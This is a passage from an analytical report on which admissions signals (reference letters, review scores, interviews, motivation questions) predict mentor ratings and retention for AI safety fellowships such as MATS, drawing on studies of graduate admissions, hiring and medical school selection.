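These differences could reflect bias or real differences in the candidates' work, and their later careers don't show which. Women published less than men with similar letters but were more likely to get a job in a top-20 department, and journals and employers may have biases of their own. Results from other fields are mixed too. Hirtle and Kovner cite several recent studies of medical residency applicants that found little or no difference between letters for men and women, and one study of master's applicants in data and computer science that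 found more positive letters for women.

Unequal access to well-known referees is easier to establish. In the 1989 economics applications, 42% of graduates of American colleges had a top or active researcher as a referee, compared with 16% of graduates of foreign colleges. Yet the foreign graduates were more likely to publish in one of four leading journals. Among those who did, only 20% of the foreign graduates had had such a referee, compared with 80% of the Americans. The comparison covers only about 30 people, but a program that required such a referee would have rejected most of the foreign applicants who went on to publish in those journals. People who apply to MATS from a country with no AI safety organization also have less access to well-known referees.

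### Asking referees better questions

A structured form, like the one MATS sends to referees, can reduce the disadvantage of having a referee who writes short letters or poor English. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* reports limited evidence that standardizing letters and asking referees to explain their ratings reduce differences between groups. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Letters of Recommendation in Academic Medicine* (2024) describes standardized letters as increasingly common in medicine.

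The form should offer several levels of praise. At North Carolina, few referees would have called an admitted student average, and most of the information came from whether they chose "exceptional" or "outstanding". The form should also ask how long the referee supervised the applicant, how many people at a similar stage they have supervised, and where the applicant ranks among them. "Second best of twelve" is harder to inflate than "outstanding", partly because a program can notice when a referee calls four different people the best.

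When a referee recommends several people, a program can also subtract the referee's average rating from each applicant's rating. An 8 is a stronger recommendation from a referee who averages 6 than from one who gives everyone else a 9. Bai and colleagues found that applicants rated above their referee's other applicants were more likely to get into a top program than their ratings alone predicted. Referees who wrote several letters also distinguished more sharply between applicants.

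However, 69% of the referees in their data wrote only one letter in seven years. Those who wrote five or more were much more likely to be leading economists, so this adjustment works best for applicants who already know prominent people. A program should not count a missing comparison against an applicant.

MATS had about 3,200 references on file for cohort 10.0, so it could build such a record over several rounds. Its two public analyses of references cover only the type and number of referees, not whether their answers predict anything. If the answers correlate with mentor ratings at 0.2, roughly the figure for papers at North Carolina, MATS would need about 195 fellows, or a little over two cohorts, for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

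## Interviews and reviewers' scores

A program chooses its own reviewers and interviewers, unlike referees, whom applicants choose. MATS reviewers scored applicants to cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. These central review scores predicted mentor ratings better than coding tests or the type of referee did, though both of those were weak predictors.

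### Scores from reading an application

MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares the reviewers with a cheaper method. In cohort 10.0, a language model sorted the skills and topics in each résumé into three tiers: "familiar" if the applicant had only encountered them, "applied" if they had used them in a project or job, and "expert" if there was evidence of deep experience, such as publications. MATS sorted applications from 8.0 and 9.0 the same way, counted the items in each tier, and tested how well the counts explained mentor ratings. The "useless signals" columns use the k/(n − 1) benchmark.

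| Signals in the formula | R², cohort 8.0 (86 fellows) | Useless signals | R², cohort 9.0 (59 fellows) | Useless signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four review scores | 0.161 | 0.047 | 0.183 | 0.069 |
| Three skill counts | 0.047 | 0.035 | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| All seven | 0.201 | 0.082 | 0.212 | 0.121 |

If reviewers' scores were unrelated to mentor ratings, a fit this good would occur by chance about once in 160 tries in cohort 8.0 and once in 40 in cohort 9.0. The adjusted R² is 0.12 in both cohorts, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. With a correlation that size, if you compare two fellows, the one with the better review scores gets the higher mentor rating about 61% of the time.

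Adding the skill counts to the review scores raised R² by 0.04 in cohort 8.0 and 0.03 in cohort 9.0, about as much as adding three random numbers would have.

The reviewers' scores also matched the mentors' ratings more closely than did the grades given to fellows' research plans during the program. Part of the difference is that MATS weighted the four review scores to fit the mentors' ratings, while a plan grade is a single number. Still, it is surprising that an application was at least as informative as a document written partway through the fellowship.

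All these figures depend on which fellows are in the sample. In cohort 8.0, the larger formula that also used coding scores and education had an R² of 0.34, compared with 0.20 for the formula without them. Coding scores were only weakly related to ratings, so they are unlikely to explain the whole increase. The larger formula covered 67 fellows instead of 86, and dropping those 19 people may have raised R² as much as adding the extra signals did.

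### Is this a fair test of automated scoring?

MATS warns against concluding from this comparison that its newer method is worse. The counts were only an input to the cohort 10.0 process, in which a language model also graded research skills, machine learning engineering, software engineering, mathematics and soft skills. MATS has not applied those grades to the older applications. Counting treats every item in a tier as equal, so a long list of familiar tools can score higher than a short list of relevant ones.

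The reviewers scored qualities close to those that mentors would later rate, including motivation, while the language model counted skills. Mission alignment makes up a quarter of the mentor rating, and a skill count doesn't measure it.

The comparison may be unfair to the reviewers too. If their scores helped decide who got into cohort 9.0, range restriction would weaken the results for those scores more than for the skill counts, which did not directly affect those decisions.

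MATS proposes running the full cohort 10.0 rubric on the older résumés. Having a language model score the reviewers' four qualities from the same applications would be even more informative. If the model predicted outcomes as well as the reviewers did, the choice of qualities would matter more than who scored them. But with 145 fellows in the two cohorts, the comparison would reliably detect only a large gap, such as a correlation of 0.35 for one method and 0.13 for the other, assuming the two sets of scores correlate at about 0.5.

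### Interviews at two student fellowships

MATS has published no interview ratings matched to outcomes. The streams' ranked lists reflect interviews, but also everything else a mentor knows. The closest available evidence comes from student groups in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many people enter AI safety through the movement. The groups' introductory fellowships consist of readings and discussions rather than research.

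Yale's group used to interview applicants, score them from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and admit the 15 or so with the highest totals. The organizers began to doubt the scores after several people who had barely got in became extremely involved. They ranked past fellows by engagement, from those who became president of the group down to those who dropped out and never came back, and compared this ranking with their interview scores.

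| Term | People interviewed | Correlation with engagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Fall 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

The four terms combined, with more weight on those with narrower intervals, give a correlation of about −0.04, with an interval from about −0.36 to 0.30. Range restriction makes the result even less conclusive. When a group admits 15 of 22 or 15 of 40 people by interview score, a correlation of 0.3 among everyone interviewed shrinks to about 0.2 among those admitted. The Yale data are therefore consistent with interviews being useless or fairly good.

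The organizers stopped selecting on the scores anyway. They argued that interviews take time and can introduce bias, so using them requires evidence of a benefit, which two years of data had not provided. This makes sense for a reading group with enough volunteers to take 30 people, because it can accept nearly everyone. If MATS dropped interviews, it would still have to reject most applicants, so it would rely more on its other signals.

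The group at the London School of Economics (LSE) had too many applicants to interview individually, so it put them in online discussions of four to six people while a facilitator listened and took notes. Applicants discussed an article, estimated the number of piano tuners in London, and debated whether it is better to save a child from malaria or remove 100 tonnes of carbon from the atmosphere. Readers separately scored the written applications for altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness, commitment and understanding of effective altruism.

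An applicant who scored one standard deviation higher in the group interview later scored 0.74 standard deviations higher for the quality of their contributions to the fellowship's discussions. None of the written criteria clearly predicted the quality of these contributions. Engagement with the group was harder to explain. People who had scored higher for altruism or prior understanding engaged more, but those who had scored higher for open-mindedness or commitment engaged less.

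These results probably come from only about ten fellows, because the total application score accounted for 35% of the variation in overall performance but the relationship was significant only at the 10% level. With so few people, the confidence interval around the correlation of 0.74 would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The organizers also reported an R² of 0.69 for a formula with six separate scores, but six scores unrelated to performance would produce an average R² of 6/9, or 0.67, in a sample of ten.

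Facilitators also judged both the interviews and the later discussions, so an early good impression could have influenced both scores. Even if the relationship is real, it shows only that people who discuss well in one setting tend to discuss well in a similar one. Neither student group measured anything close to research performance. Contributing to a seminar is a small part of a MATS project, and attending social events doesn't show that someone can run an experiment.

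### What employers have learned

Employers have much more data. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a common standard. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare their revised estimates of how well selection methods predict job performance with an influential set from 1998. The last column gives the correlation that about nine settings in ten would exceed.

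| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Most of the older estimates were too high because researchers had measured range restriction in studies that followed applicants into a job, where it can be severe, and used the result to correct all studies. But about 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job. Few of those people had been hired using the method under study, so their scores usually varied nearly as much as applicants' scores.

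Structured interviews now have the highest average correlation with performance, at 0.42, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. This difference is large in practice. A program that admitted the top 10% of applicants by structured interview could expect them to perform 0.74 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 0.33 if it used unstructured interviews.

But these are averages, and the correlations vary a lot between settings. If they follow bell curves, a structured interview in one randomly chosen setting would predict worse than an unstructured interview in another about 18% of the time. So writing a list of standard questions doesn't guarantee a fellowship a correlation of 0.42.

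It would also see a lower correlation in its own records, because the estimates are corrected for errors in supervisors' ratings. With the reliability of 0.52 that Kuncel and colleagues assumed for faculty ratings, a true correlation of 0.42 would appear as 0.30. That is slightly below the 0.35 for the central review scores, although that figure assumes the best possible weights.

Sackett and colleagues point out that several of the strongest methods suit applicants who already know the job. Testing people on skills they will learn after being hired makes little sense, and the available studies don't show whether structured interviews work equally well for inexperienced people. Many fellowship applicants can already program or do research but are new to AI safety, so questions about their past research may be more useful than questions about the field.

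Interviewers can also ask about almost anything. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a reply to Sackett and colleagues, argues that validity depends on how well the quality being measured matches the outcome. An interview about motivation might predict who stays in the field but not who can debug an experiment. MATS could test whether its reviewers' motivation score predicts mentors' scores for mission alignment better than their scores for research execution. It has published only the motivation score's relationship with the average of the four mentor scores.

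### When an interview makes a forecast worse

Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, tested whether an unstructured interview can make predictions worse or whether selectors can ignore an unhelpful one. At Carnegie Mellon University, 76 students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, they were told the student's earlier grade average and that it was the best statistical predictor available. Most also predicted the grades of a second student whom they had not met.

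Predictions made after an interview had a correlation of 0.31 with actual grades, compared with 0.61 for predictions made without one. The earlier grade average alone had a correlation of 0.65. Dana and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions after interviews to dilution, in which irrelevant details make people rely less on good information.

In some interviews, the interviewee secretly switched to random answers after the halfway break. They said yes if the last two words of a question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. No interviewer exposed the trick, and those who got random answers rated the interview as useful as the other interviewers did. Dana and colleagues attribute this to sensemaking, the tendency to build a coherent story out of almost anything. An interviewer can treat a surprising answer as an interesting side of the person and adjust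 the next question to fit.

The evidence that interviews make predictions worse is weaker than the evidence that they create false confidence. The first study had only seven sets of grades, so its correlation of 0.65 has a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.94. In a second study, in which 64 students watched recorded interviews, earlier grades correlated only 0.37 with later ones. The students' predictions were about equally poor with an interview (0.28) and without one (0.26). The two studies combined still show worse predictions after interviews, but they used untrained students and a task for which the files already contained a strong predictor.

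People seem to overrate interviews. In a third study, Dana and colleagues described the methods to 169 students and asked which they would want to make accurate predictions. Most (57%) preferred an interview with random answers to no interview.

Simple arithmetic shows how a selector with a real but weak signal can do worse by using it. Suppose the reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.35 with performance, an unstructured interview has one of 0.19, and the two are unrelated. If the program puts both on the same scale and gives the interview w times the weight of the reviewers' scores, the combined score has a correlation of

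(0.35 + 0.19w)/√(1 + w²).

With equal weights this is 0.38, a small improvement. With double weight on the interview it is 0.33, which is worse than not interviewing anyone. A mentor who talks to an applicant for half an hour and reads the reviewers' scores in a minute could easily give the conversation that much weight without noticing. Fixing the weights before the interviews begin would prevent this.

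### Students who got in after a rejection

Medical schools have occasionally found out by accident how rejected applicants would have performed. In 1979, a change in the law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to take 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of unstructured interviews. As Dana and colleagues recount, DeVaul and colleagues reported in 1987 that by the end of training and one further year, the initially rejected and initially accepted students showed no meaningful differences in dropout, academic performance, clinical performance or honors.

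This is better evidence than a correlation among admitted students, but a weak relationship could still have gone unnoticed. Suppose the comparison group had 150 students and had scored 1.5 standard deviations higher in interviews. If interview scores correlated with performance at 0.19, the performance gap would be about 0.29 standard deviations, and a study of this size would miss it more than half the time. If the correlation were 0.42, the gap would be 0.63, which the study would almost certainly have detected. The Houston result is therefore strong evidence that those interviews were not a good guide to performance, but it doesn't show that they were worthless.

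Dutch medical schools deliberately created a similar comparison. According to *Selection into medicine*, Maastricht filled 50 to 60% of its places from 2011 to 2013 through its own selection procedure and the rest through a national lottery. Applicants who failed the selection could still enter the lottery, so some of them studied alongside those who had passed.

Results from such comparisons conflict. *Quality Assurance of Undergraduate Medical Education in Israel by Continuous Monitoring* cites a 2020 Dutch study in which selected students outperformed initially rejected ones by 12 to 19%, and another in which selected students did no better than those admitted by lottery. *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions* reviews the wider evidence and calls it inconclusive. Many studies found no significant differences, and the differences that appeared seemed to shrink as students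 progressed.

Selected students may do better for reasons the selectors didn't see. In *The effect of curriculum sample selection for medical school*, which covers another Dutch school, selected students had an average school grade of 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for those who failed the selection and got in by lottery, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Some studies also found that people who took part in a selection procedure did better than those who entered only the lottery, perhaps because an application that takes work attracts more committed applicants. If so, a demanding procedure could improve a class even if the selectors' scores were useless.

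Other medical studies cover only people who got in, and they also disagree. *A Critical Disconnect* (Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, 2020) followed doctors who had joined five emergency medicine programs in the United States. A doctor's position on the program's ranked list of applicants did not predict any of 23 competencies after the first year, once the analysis adjusted for grades, test scores and a standardized evaluation letter. The study left out interview scores because each program interviewed differently, but it treated list position as partly reflecting the impression an applicant made. Only 213 doctors had complete data, all of them ranked high enough to get in.

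*The roles of personal interview and cognitive abilities at admission* found that medical students with higher admission interview ratings later got better ratings for their sixth-year hospital work in internal medicine. The students with the top hospital ratings had interview scores only 0.1 points higher on average, but admitted students' scores fell in a narrow range, so a small gap could still be informative. Hospital work involves a lot of talking to people, which an interviewer can observe directly. Faculty interviews at North Carolina had no clear relationship with publishing, which involves much less talking to people.

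### Panels that award early-career grants

Grant panels face a problem closer to a fellowship's, since they judge a young researcher's promise from a proposal and past record. In *Early career grants, performance, and careers*, Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2015) studied 260 applications for early-career grants in three social science fields and measured the applicants' output and citations about ten years later. Grant winners did somewhat better than the unsuccessful applicants as a whole, but no better than the best-performing unsuccessful applicants.

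The second comparison is a hard test of the panels because it leaves out the applicants they were most clearly right to reject. Even so, the panels turned down a group who did as well as those they funded. The winners also later had better careers, but part of their modest lead over the whole unsuccessful group may come from the grant's money and prestige rather than the panels' good judgment.

This fits how the MATS review scores performed. Experts who read a file can separate stronger from weaker applicants to some extent, but they miss many people who would have done well. The social scientists' results also suggest caution about close decisions, because a panel might reliably reject a weak proposal and still be unable to tell which of two good applicants will be more productive in ten years.

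### What makes a rating informative

Structured interviews help partly because they stop differences between interviewers from looking like differences between applicants. *Validity of Interviews for Admissions Evaluation*, an older review of professional school admissions, suggests that the greatest source of error is probably disagreement among interviewers about which traits they want. If one interviewer likes confidence and another likes caution, an applicant's score will depend on who interviews them.

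Structure improves the scoring of written answers in the same way. The Existential Risk Alliance runs a summer research fellowship on threats to humanity's survival, and in 2023 it hired 31 people from 631 applications. In *Hiring Retrospective*, OscarD (2023) concludes that the same person should have marked a given question for every applicant, instead of scoring all of one applicant's answers together.

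Having one person mark the same question for every applicant could make scores more accurate than having one person mark each whole application. In a simple model, applicants differ in quality with a variance of 1, markers differ in strictness with a variance of 0.5, and each answer adds noise with a variance of 1. Applications have four questions. If a different person marks each application, the average score has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 1/4 = 1.75, and its correlation with quality is 1/√1.75, or 0.76. If each question has a single marker, that marker's strictness affects every applicant equally, so it doesn't add to the differences between their scores. The correlation rises to 1/√1.25, or 0.89, with no extra marking. Marking by question also makes it harder for a brilliant first answer to raise the scores for the other three.

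How closely a question resembles the later work also matters, because consistent scoring doesn't help if the question is about the wrong thing. Sackett and colleagues use an old distinction between signs and samples. A sign is a general trait that someone believes the job requires, such as intelligence or conscientiousness. A sample is a piece of the job itself, or an account of having done something similar. Samples tend to predict better. The LSE results follow the same pattern on a tiny scale, since a group discussion predicted later group discussions and scores for open-mindedness did not.

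For a research fellowship, a structured interview built on work samples might show every applicant the same puzzling result and ask what could have caused it and which experiment they would run next. Interviewers would agree beforehand on what a good answer includes. They could also ask each applicant to describe a time when one of their own results turned out to be wrong, and how they found out. A friendly conversation about the applicant's interests may still help a mentor decide whether they would work well together, but it should get its own score so the program can learn how well that score predicts later success.

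Comparing those scores with mentor ratings can mislead if the same mentor gives both, because the interview may appear to predict performance when it has only predicted the mentor's taste. To avoid this, MATS could have a different mentor from the same field conduct the structured interview, record the score before anyone sees the stream's ranking, and keep it from the supervising mentor until the final ratings are in.

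## What predicts who stays in the field

No public study links information in AI safety fellows' applications to retention, meaning whether they still work on AI safety some time after the program. MATS is best placed to produce one because it has both kinds of data. But MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists eight analyses, and the only one about careers describes where alumni work without relating that to their applications. The evidence on retention is therefore indirect.

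### How many fellows stay

Several programs besides MATS publish a retention figure. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which trains people for policy research, gives one in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). LASR Labs, a program for technical researchers, also publishes one, and the Berkeley research center Constellation gives one in *Astra Fellowship*. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and Pivotal.

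| People counted | Share staying | What counted as staying | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programs | 78% | Working or interning on alignment or control, or doing alignment research independently | 72 survey answers in 2024, a 46% response rate |
| MATS, finished before 2025 | 80% | Working on AI safety or security | Not stated |
| MATS, finished before 2026 | 75% | Working on AI safety or security | Not stated |
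| MATS, extension in spring and summer 2024 | 61% | Working full-time on AI safety about five months later | 18 of 36 fellows |
| Clay, nine fellowships | About 80% | Clay's own judgment | 647 LinkedIn profiles |
| GovAI | About 60% | In a longer-term AI governance role after a year | "Recent data" |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Not stated |
| Constellation, first Astra cohort | Over 80% | Working full-time in AI safety | Not stated |

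Much of the variation comes from how programs define staying in the field. Among the 18 people who answered after the 2024 extension, another 22% were doing some safety-related work, and counting them would raise the figure from 61% to 83%. GovAI's 60% leaves out people in graduate school, in temporary jobs, or in AI safety work outside governance, most of whom MATS would presumably count. So the table doesn't show that MATS keeps a larger share of its fellows than GovAI does.

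LASR Labs' wording would also cover someone who took a safety job and later quit. Constellation's wording describes current jobs, but a recruiting post also titled *Astra Fellowship* says that 80% of the first cohort "landed" full-time roles, which doesn't show whether they still hold them. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* gives no rate. It lists employers for 27 of the fellowship's more than 200 alumni, and one entry appears out of date. It places the person at GovAI, but a profile on the same page says they now work at Microsoft.

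Jobs at the companies building the most advanced AI are especially hard to classify. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the people in the dataset worked at these companies outside an explicit safety team. In the 2024 MATS survey, only one respondent in 72 reported working on AI capabilities. But fellows classified their own work, and some people on safety teams ticked both boxes.

### Who answers, and who can be found

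A 46% response rate leaves a lot of room for error. Of about 157 alumni, 72 responded and about 85 didn't. The true share still in the field could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 had stayed, to 90%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but even a moderate bias could matter. If 65% of alumni had really stayed, and 55% of them answered compared with 29% of those who had left, MATS would have got the same results it reported, a 46% response rate with 78% of respondents still in the field.

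People who left would probably answer less often because they have less contact with the program and may not enjoy explaining a career change. This problem seems to have been worse in MATS's 2025 survey. The cohort figures in MATS's table imply that about 101 of 106 respondents, or 95%, worked at an AI safety organization. If the true share was 80%, people who stayed were about five times as likely to answer as people who left. The accompanying text gives only "50–80%+", so MATS may also have classified some jobs too generously.

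MATS's later figures of 80% and 75% could be more reliable. In 2024 MATS said it was separately researching where each former fellow had ended up, since that information is usually public. If the later figures come from that research, they don't depend on who answers surveys, but they still depend on what MATS counts as safety work.

The drop from 80% to 75% could have happened without more of the older alumni leaving the field. MATS counted 446 fellows by the end of 2025, roughly 170 of them from that year's two cohorts. If 80% of the older alumni were still in the field, about two thirds of the newer ones must have been. Newer alumni have had less time to find a job, so some may still have been looking. Older alumni may also have begun to leave, and the published figures can't separate the two explanations.

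LinkedIn data has a different bias. Clay could include only people who list their fellowship publicly, and found 218 from MATS, just under half of its fellows at the time. People who work in AI safety have more reason to list MATS than people who have moved to unrelated jobs. If 60% of stayers and 40% of leavers listed their fellowship, a true retention rate of 73% would look like 80%. People in sensitive government jobs may have no profile, which would make the measured rate too low.

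Clay's 647 profiles also include people who were still in a fellowship and so were in the field by definition. If they were a tenth of the total, retention among the rest would be 78%. Clay extracted the data with AI tools, decided case by case and without a formal definition who worked in AI safety, and calls the result directional. Some commenters who know the field were surprised that retention was so high. The agreement between Clay's 80% and MATS's 80% is therefore weak confirmation, especially since a third of Clay's profiles came from MATS.

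Retention is probably between 60% and 80% for most of these programs, depending on the definition. A program could have a high rate without having caused it, because people already committed to AI safety are more likely to apply.

### Too few leavers to compare

High retention is good news for a fellowship, but it makes admissions signals hard to test. To find out whether a signal predicts staying, an analyst compares the average score of people who stayed with that of people who left. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the gap is

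√(1/stayers + 1/leavers),

so the smaller group limits the precision. In a cohort of 100 with 80% retention, this is √(1/80 + 1/20) = 0.25. An analyst has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.70 standard deviations. That would be a very strong signal by the standards of this field. The gap in first-author papers between future biomedical faculty and their classmates was 0.55, and a study of 100 fellows would miss a gap that size about 40% of the time.

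Detecting a more realistic gap of 0.3 standard deviations, equivalent to an AUC of 0.58, would require about 545 fellows. If half of all fellows left, 350 would be enough. At the 95% retention implied by the 2025 survey, it would take more than 1,800. The survey included only five leavers, so it could detect only a very large difference.

A sample of all MATS alumni from before 2026 would be almost large enough to detect a gap of 0.3. But MATS did not collect the same signals throughout that period, so no test of a signal could include all of them.

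Loose definitions of staying in the field weaken the comparison further. Suppose 70 of 100 fellows stayed, but a loose definition counts 80. Then one eighth of the people counted as stayers had left, which shrinks the measured gap between stayers and leavers by one eighth. Range restriction is also a problem, because a program that selects for commitment will have few uncommitted fellows to study.

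### Signals of motivation

Motivation is the most obvious thing to look for in someone who will stay. MATS reviewers scored it in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, but MATS has not published a comparison of those scores with who stayed. More detail is available for cohort 10.0, but only about admission.

Applicants to that cohort ranked several AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. Applicants also reported how long they had been involved in AI safety and which kinds of activity they had taken part in, such as courses or research programs. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports how well each signal predicted whether a stream would rank the applicant. The last column shows what each signal added to the application composite in a separate MATS analysis.

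| Signal | AUC, all applicants (95% interval) | AUC, empirical applicants at stream review | AUC added to the composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-ranking score | 0.65 (0.61 to 0.69) | 0.61 (0.56 to 0.66) | 0.028 (−0.006 to 0.062) |
| Years of involvement | 0.60 (0.55 to 0.65) | 0.57 (0.51 to 0.63) | 0.014 (−0.014 to 0.043) |
| Number of kinds of activity | 0.53 (0.50 to 0.55) | 0.52 (0.49 to 0.54) | −0.002 (−0.013 to 0.008) |

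Streams ranked 3.8% of applicants in the bottom fifth on the risk question and 15.1% of those in the top fifth, with a steady rise in between. MATS's own figures suggest that the score remains predictive at stream review, since about three quarters of its advantage over guessing remains at that stage. MATS nevertheless concludes that the score predicts little more once applicants get there.

MATS recommends keeping the question as a quick screen. Rejecting the bottom fifth would have removed 449 applicants, about 17 of whom a stream wanted. Those 17 were about 9% of everyone the streams ranked, a fairly small loss if reviewers' time is scarce.

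However, the score measures agreement with MATS about which risks matter most, which is an imperfect sign of motivation. An applicant who cares deeply about AI risk but disagrees with the reference order will score badly, while someone with no interest can score well by reading a few articles or asking a language model what AI safety researchers worry about. Scoring well this way will become easier if applicants learn that the question counts.

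The number of activities predicted barely better than guessing, perhaps because a short course counts the same as months of research. MATS suggests asking applicants what they built, published or contributed instead. An error in the form also mixed up the follow-up questions about particular courses and programs, so MATS couldn't easily check whether some were more informative than others. Years of involvement predicted slightly better, but only 1,235 of the 2,203 applicants gave a usable answer. Someone who reports five years of involvement may also have followed AI safety without doing much about it.

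None of these results are evidence about retention. A stream selects for people who will do well on a project starting in a few months, and it may favor applicants who know the arguments about AI risk because they need less introduction. Years of involvement may predict who stays better than who gets in, since someone who has kept up an interest for several years has already shown some persistence, but nobody seems to have tested this.

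Clay's data could provide a first check by comparing retention among people with and without an earlier AI safety fellowship. About 12% of people in the dataset had done another such fellowship before the one Clay studied, and 11% did another afterward. The comparison would be straightforward, and Clay lists retention by year as an open question that the data could answer. However, the comparison would miss some engagement, because people often leave less competitive programs off their profiles.

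Mentors' ratings of mission alignment may be a better early sign of who will stay, because a mentor has watched the fellow for weeks. Fellows with high coding-test scores received lower ratings. If mission alignment predicts staying, a program that selects heavily on coding may lose more of its fellows later. This is speculation until MATS compares the ratings with its alumni records.

### Jobs, money and supervisors

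Some people leave because they can't find work. Five months after MATS's 2024 extension, three of the 18 fellows it followed up were unemployed. MATS attributed such cases partly to the shortage of safety jobs, and partly to fellows having no backup plan or too little technical skill and research experience. Several fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company's safety team, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join such a company and succeeded. One person got a technical job at one, outside safety.

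Sixteen fellows described their worries near the end of the extension. At least 60% mentioned competition for a limited number of jobs, and a similar share worried about whether they had enough experience. Between 30% and 50% mentioned visas, and about as many mentioned funding. Fewer than a third doubted their motivation. The obstacles for these fellows were mainly practical, but they had already chosen to spend four more months on research, so they were probably more motivated than most.

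Funding is a particular problem for independent researchers, who made up 29% of respondents in the 2024 alumni survey. They count as having stayed in the field, but many depend on grants that last only months. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to continue with. If that person left the field, it would be weak evidence of a lack of commitment.

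Ryan Kidd of MATS puts more weight on ability. In the January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said there would always be AI safety jobs for the best people, and that hiring managers had money but struggled to find anyone good enough. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year. Kidd said fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average, but gave no figures.

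The two accounts overlap, since a job shortage most hurts the people closest to the hiring bar, but they have different implications for admissions. Research skill should predict retention when jobs are scarce, because skilled people get hired, while motivation should matter more when jobs are plentiful, because most of those who leave will have chosen to. A signal that predicted staying among fellows who finished in 2024 might therefore not predict it among those who finish in 2027.

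Doctoral programs have kept better records, but they too have struggled to predict at admission who will leave. In the studies by Kuncel and colleagues and by Brass and colleagues, college grades, general test scores and even an admissions committee's overall score were weak predictors of who would leave. GRE subject tests were better predictors. People who know a subject well at the start may be more interested in it or have a more realistic idea of what studying it involves. If the same is true of AI safety, a test of what applicants know about the field might predict who stays better than the number of courses they have taken.

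What happens after admission also seems to matter in science. Duan and colleagues found that postdocs were more likely to stay in academia if their publication rate had risen since the PhD, which no doctoral admissions committee could have known. But weak prediction at entry may also partly reflect personal qualities that applications fail to capture.

A fellowship can influence how well participants are matched with supervisors. In the 2024 survey, 72% of MATS alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value. Mentors with little time or experience generally provided less value. One respondent said that without the connections they made at MATS, they probably wouldn't be as committed to an AI safety career. Another said the program had made them feel out of place in the field and had slowed their involvement. If experiences like these are common,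 two equally motivated applicants could end up with quite different careers because they joined different streams.

MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, which is too few fellows per mentor to estimate each mentor's effect on retention. It could instead group mentors by how many hours a week they spend with each fellow and compare retention between the groups, after allowing for differences in the fellows' applications. It could also compare fellows who need a visa to work near the main AI safety organizations with fellows who don't. Needing a visa has little to do with skill or motivation, so a large gap in retention between otherwise similar fellows would suggest that practical obstacles strongly affect who stays.

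Programs would learn more by asking former fellows why they left. Suppose 20% of fellows leave, half because they lost interest and half because they couldn't find a job. Suppose also that only those who lost interest had scored lower for motivation at admission, by 0.6 standard deviations. The average gap between everyone who left and those who stayed would then be 0.3 standard deviations, which takes about 545 fellows to detect. Comparing only those who lost interest with those who stayed would take about 245.

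GovAI may be the first program to use career records in this way. It has built its first comprehensive database of what alumni did after the program and plans to use it to refine how it selects fellows. Its strict definition of staying should help, because a 60/40 split between alumni who stayed and alumni who left provides more information than an 80/20 split. GovAI would need about 365 alumni to detect a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, and it expects to host around 100 seasonal fellows in 2026.

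## What the signals predict when combined

Several weak signals can add up to a useful forecast if they provide different information. MATS has combined signals by fitting formulas to the mentor ratings of past fellows. For cohort 10.0, it also built the application composite, whose weights it chose by judgment.

### Formulas fitted to mentor ratings

MATS used five signals for cohort 7.0: the coding-test score, education, and the three skill counts from applicants' résumés. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, it added the four central review scores, which by themselves had R² values of 0.16 and 0.18 in slightly different samples.

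| Cohort | Fellows | Signals | R² | Average R² for useless signals | Adjusted R² | Expected R² for new fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The figure for cohort 7.0 is no better than chance, but the figure for cohort 8.0 would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand.

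The last column estimates how well each formula would predict the ratings of another group of similar fellows if MATS kept the weights fixed. It uses an equation from the appendix to a review by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013). With A for the adjusted R², n fellows and k signals, the expected R² is

((n − k − 3) × A² + A) / ((n − 2k − 2) × A + k).

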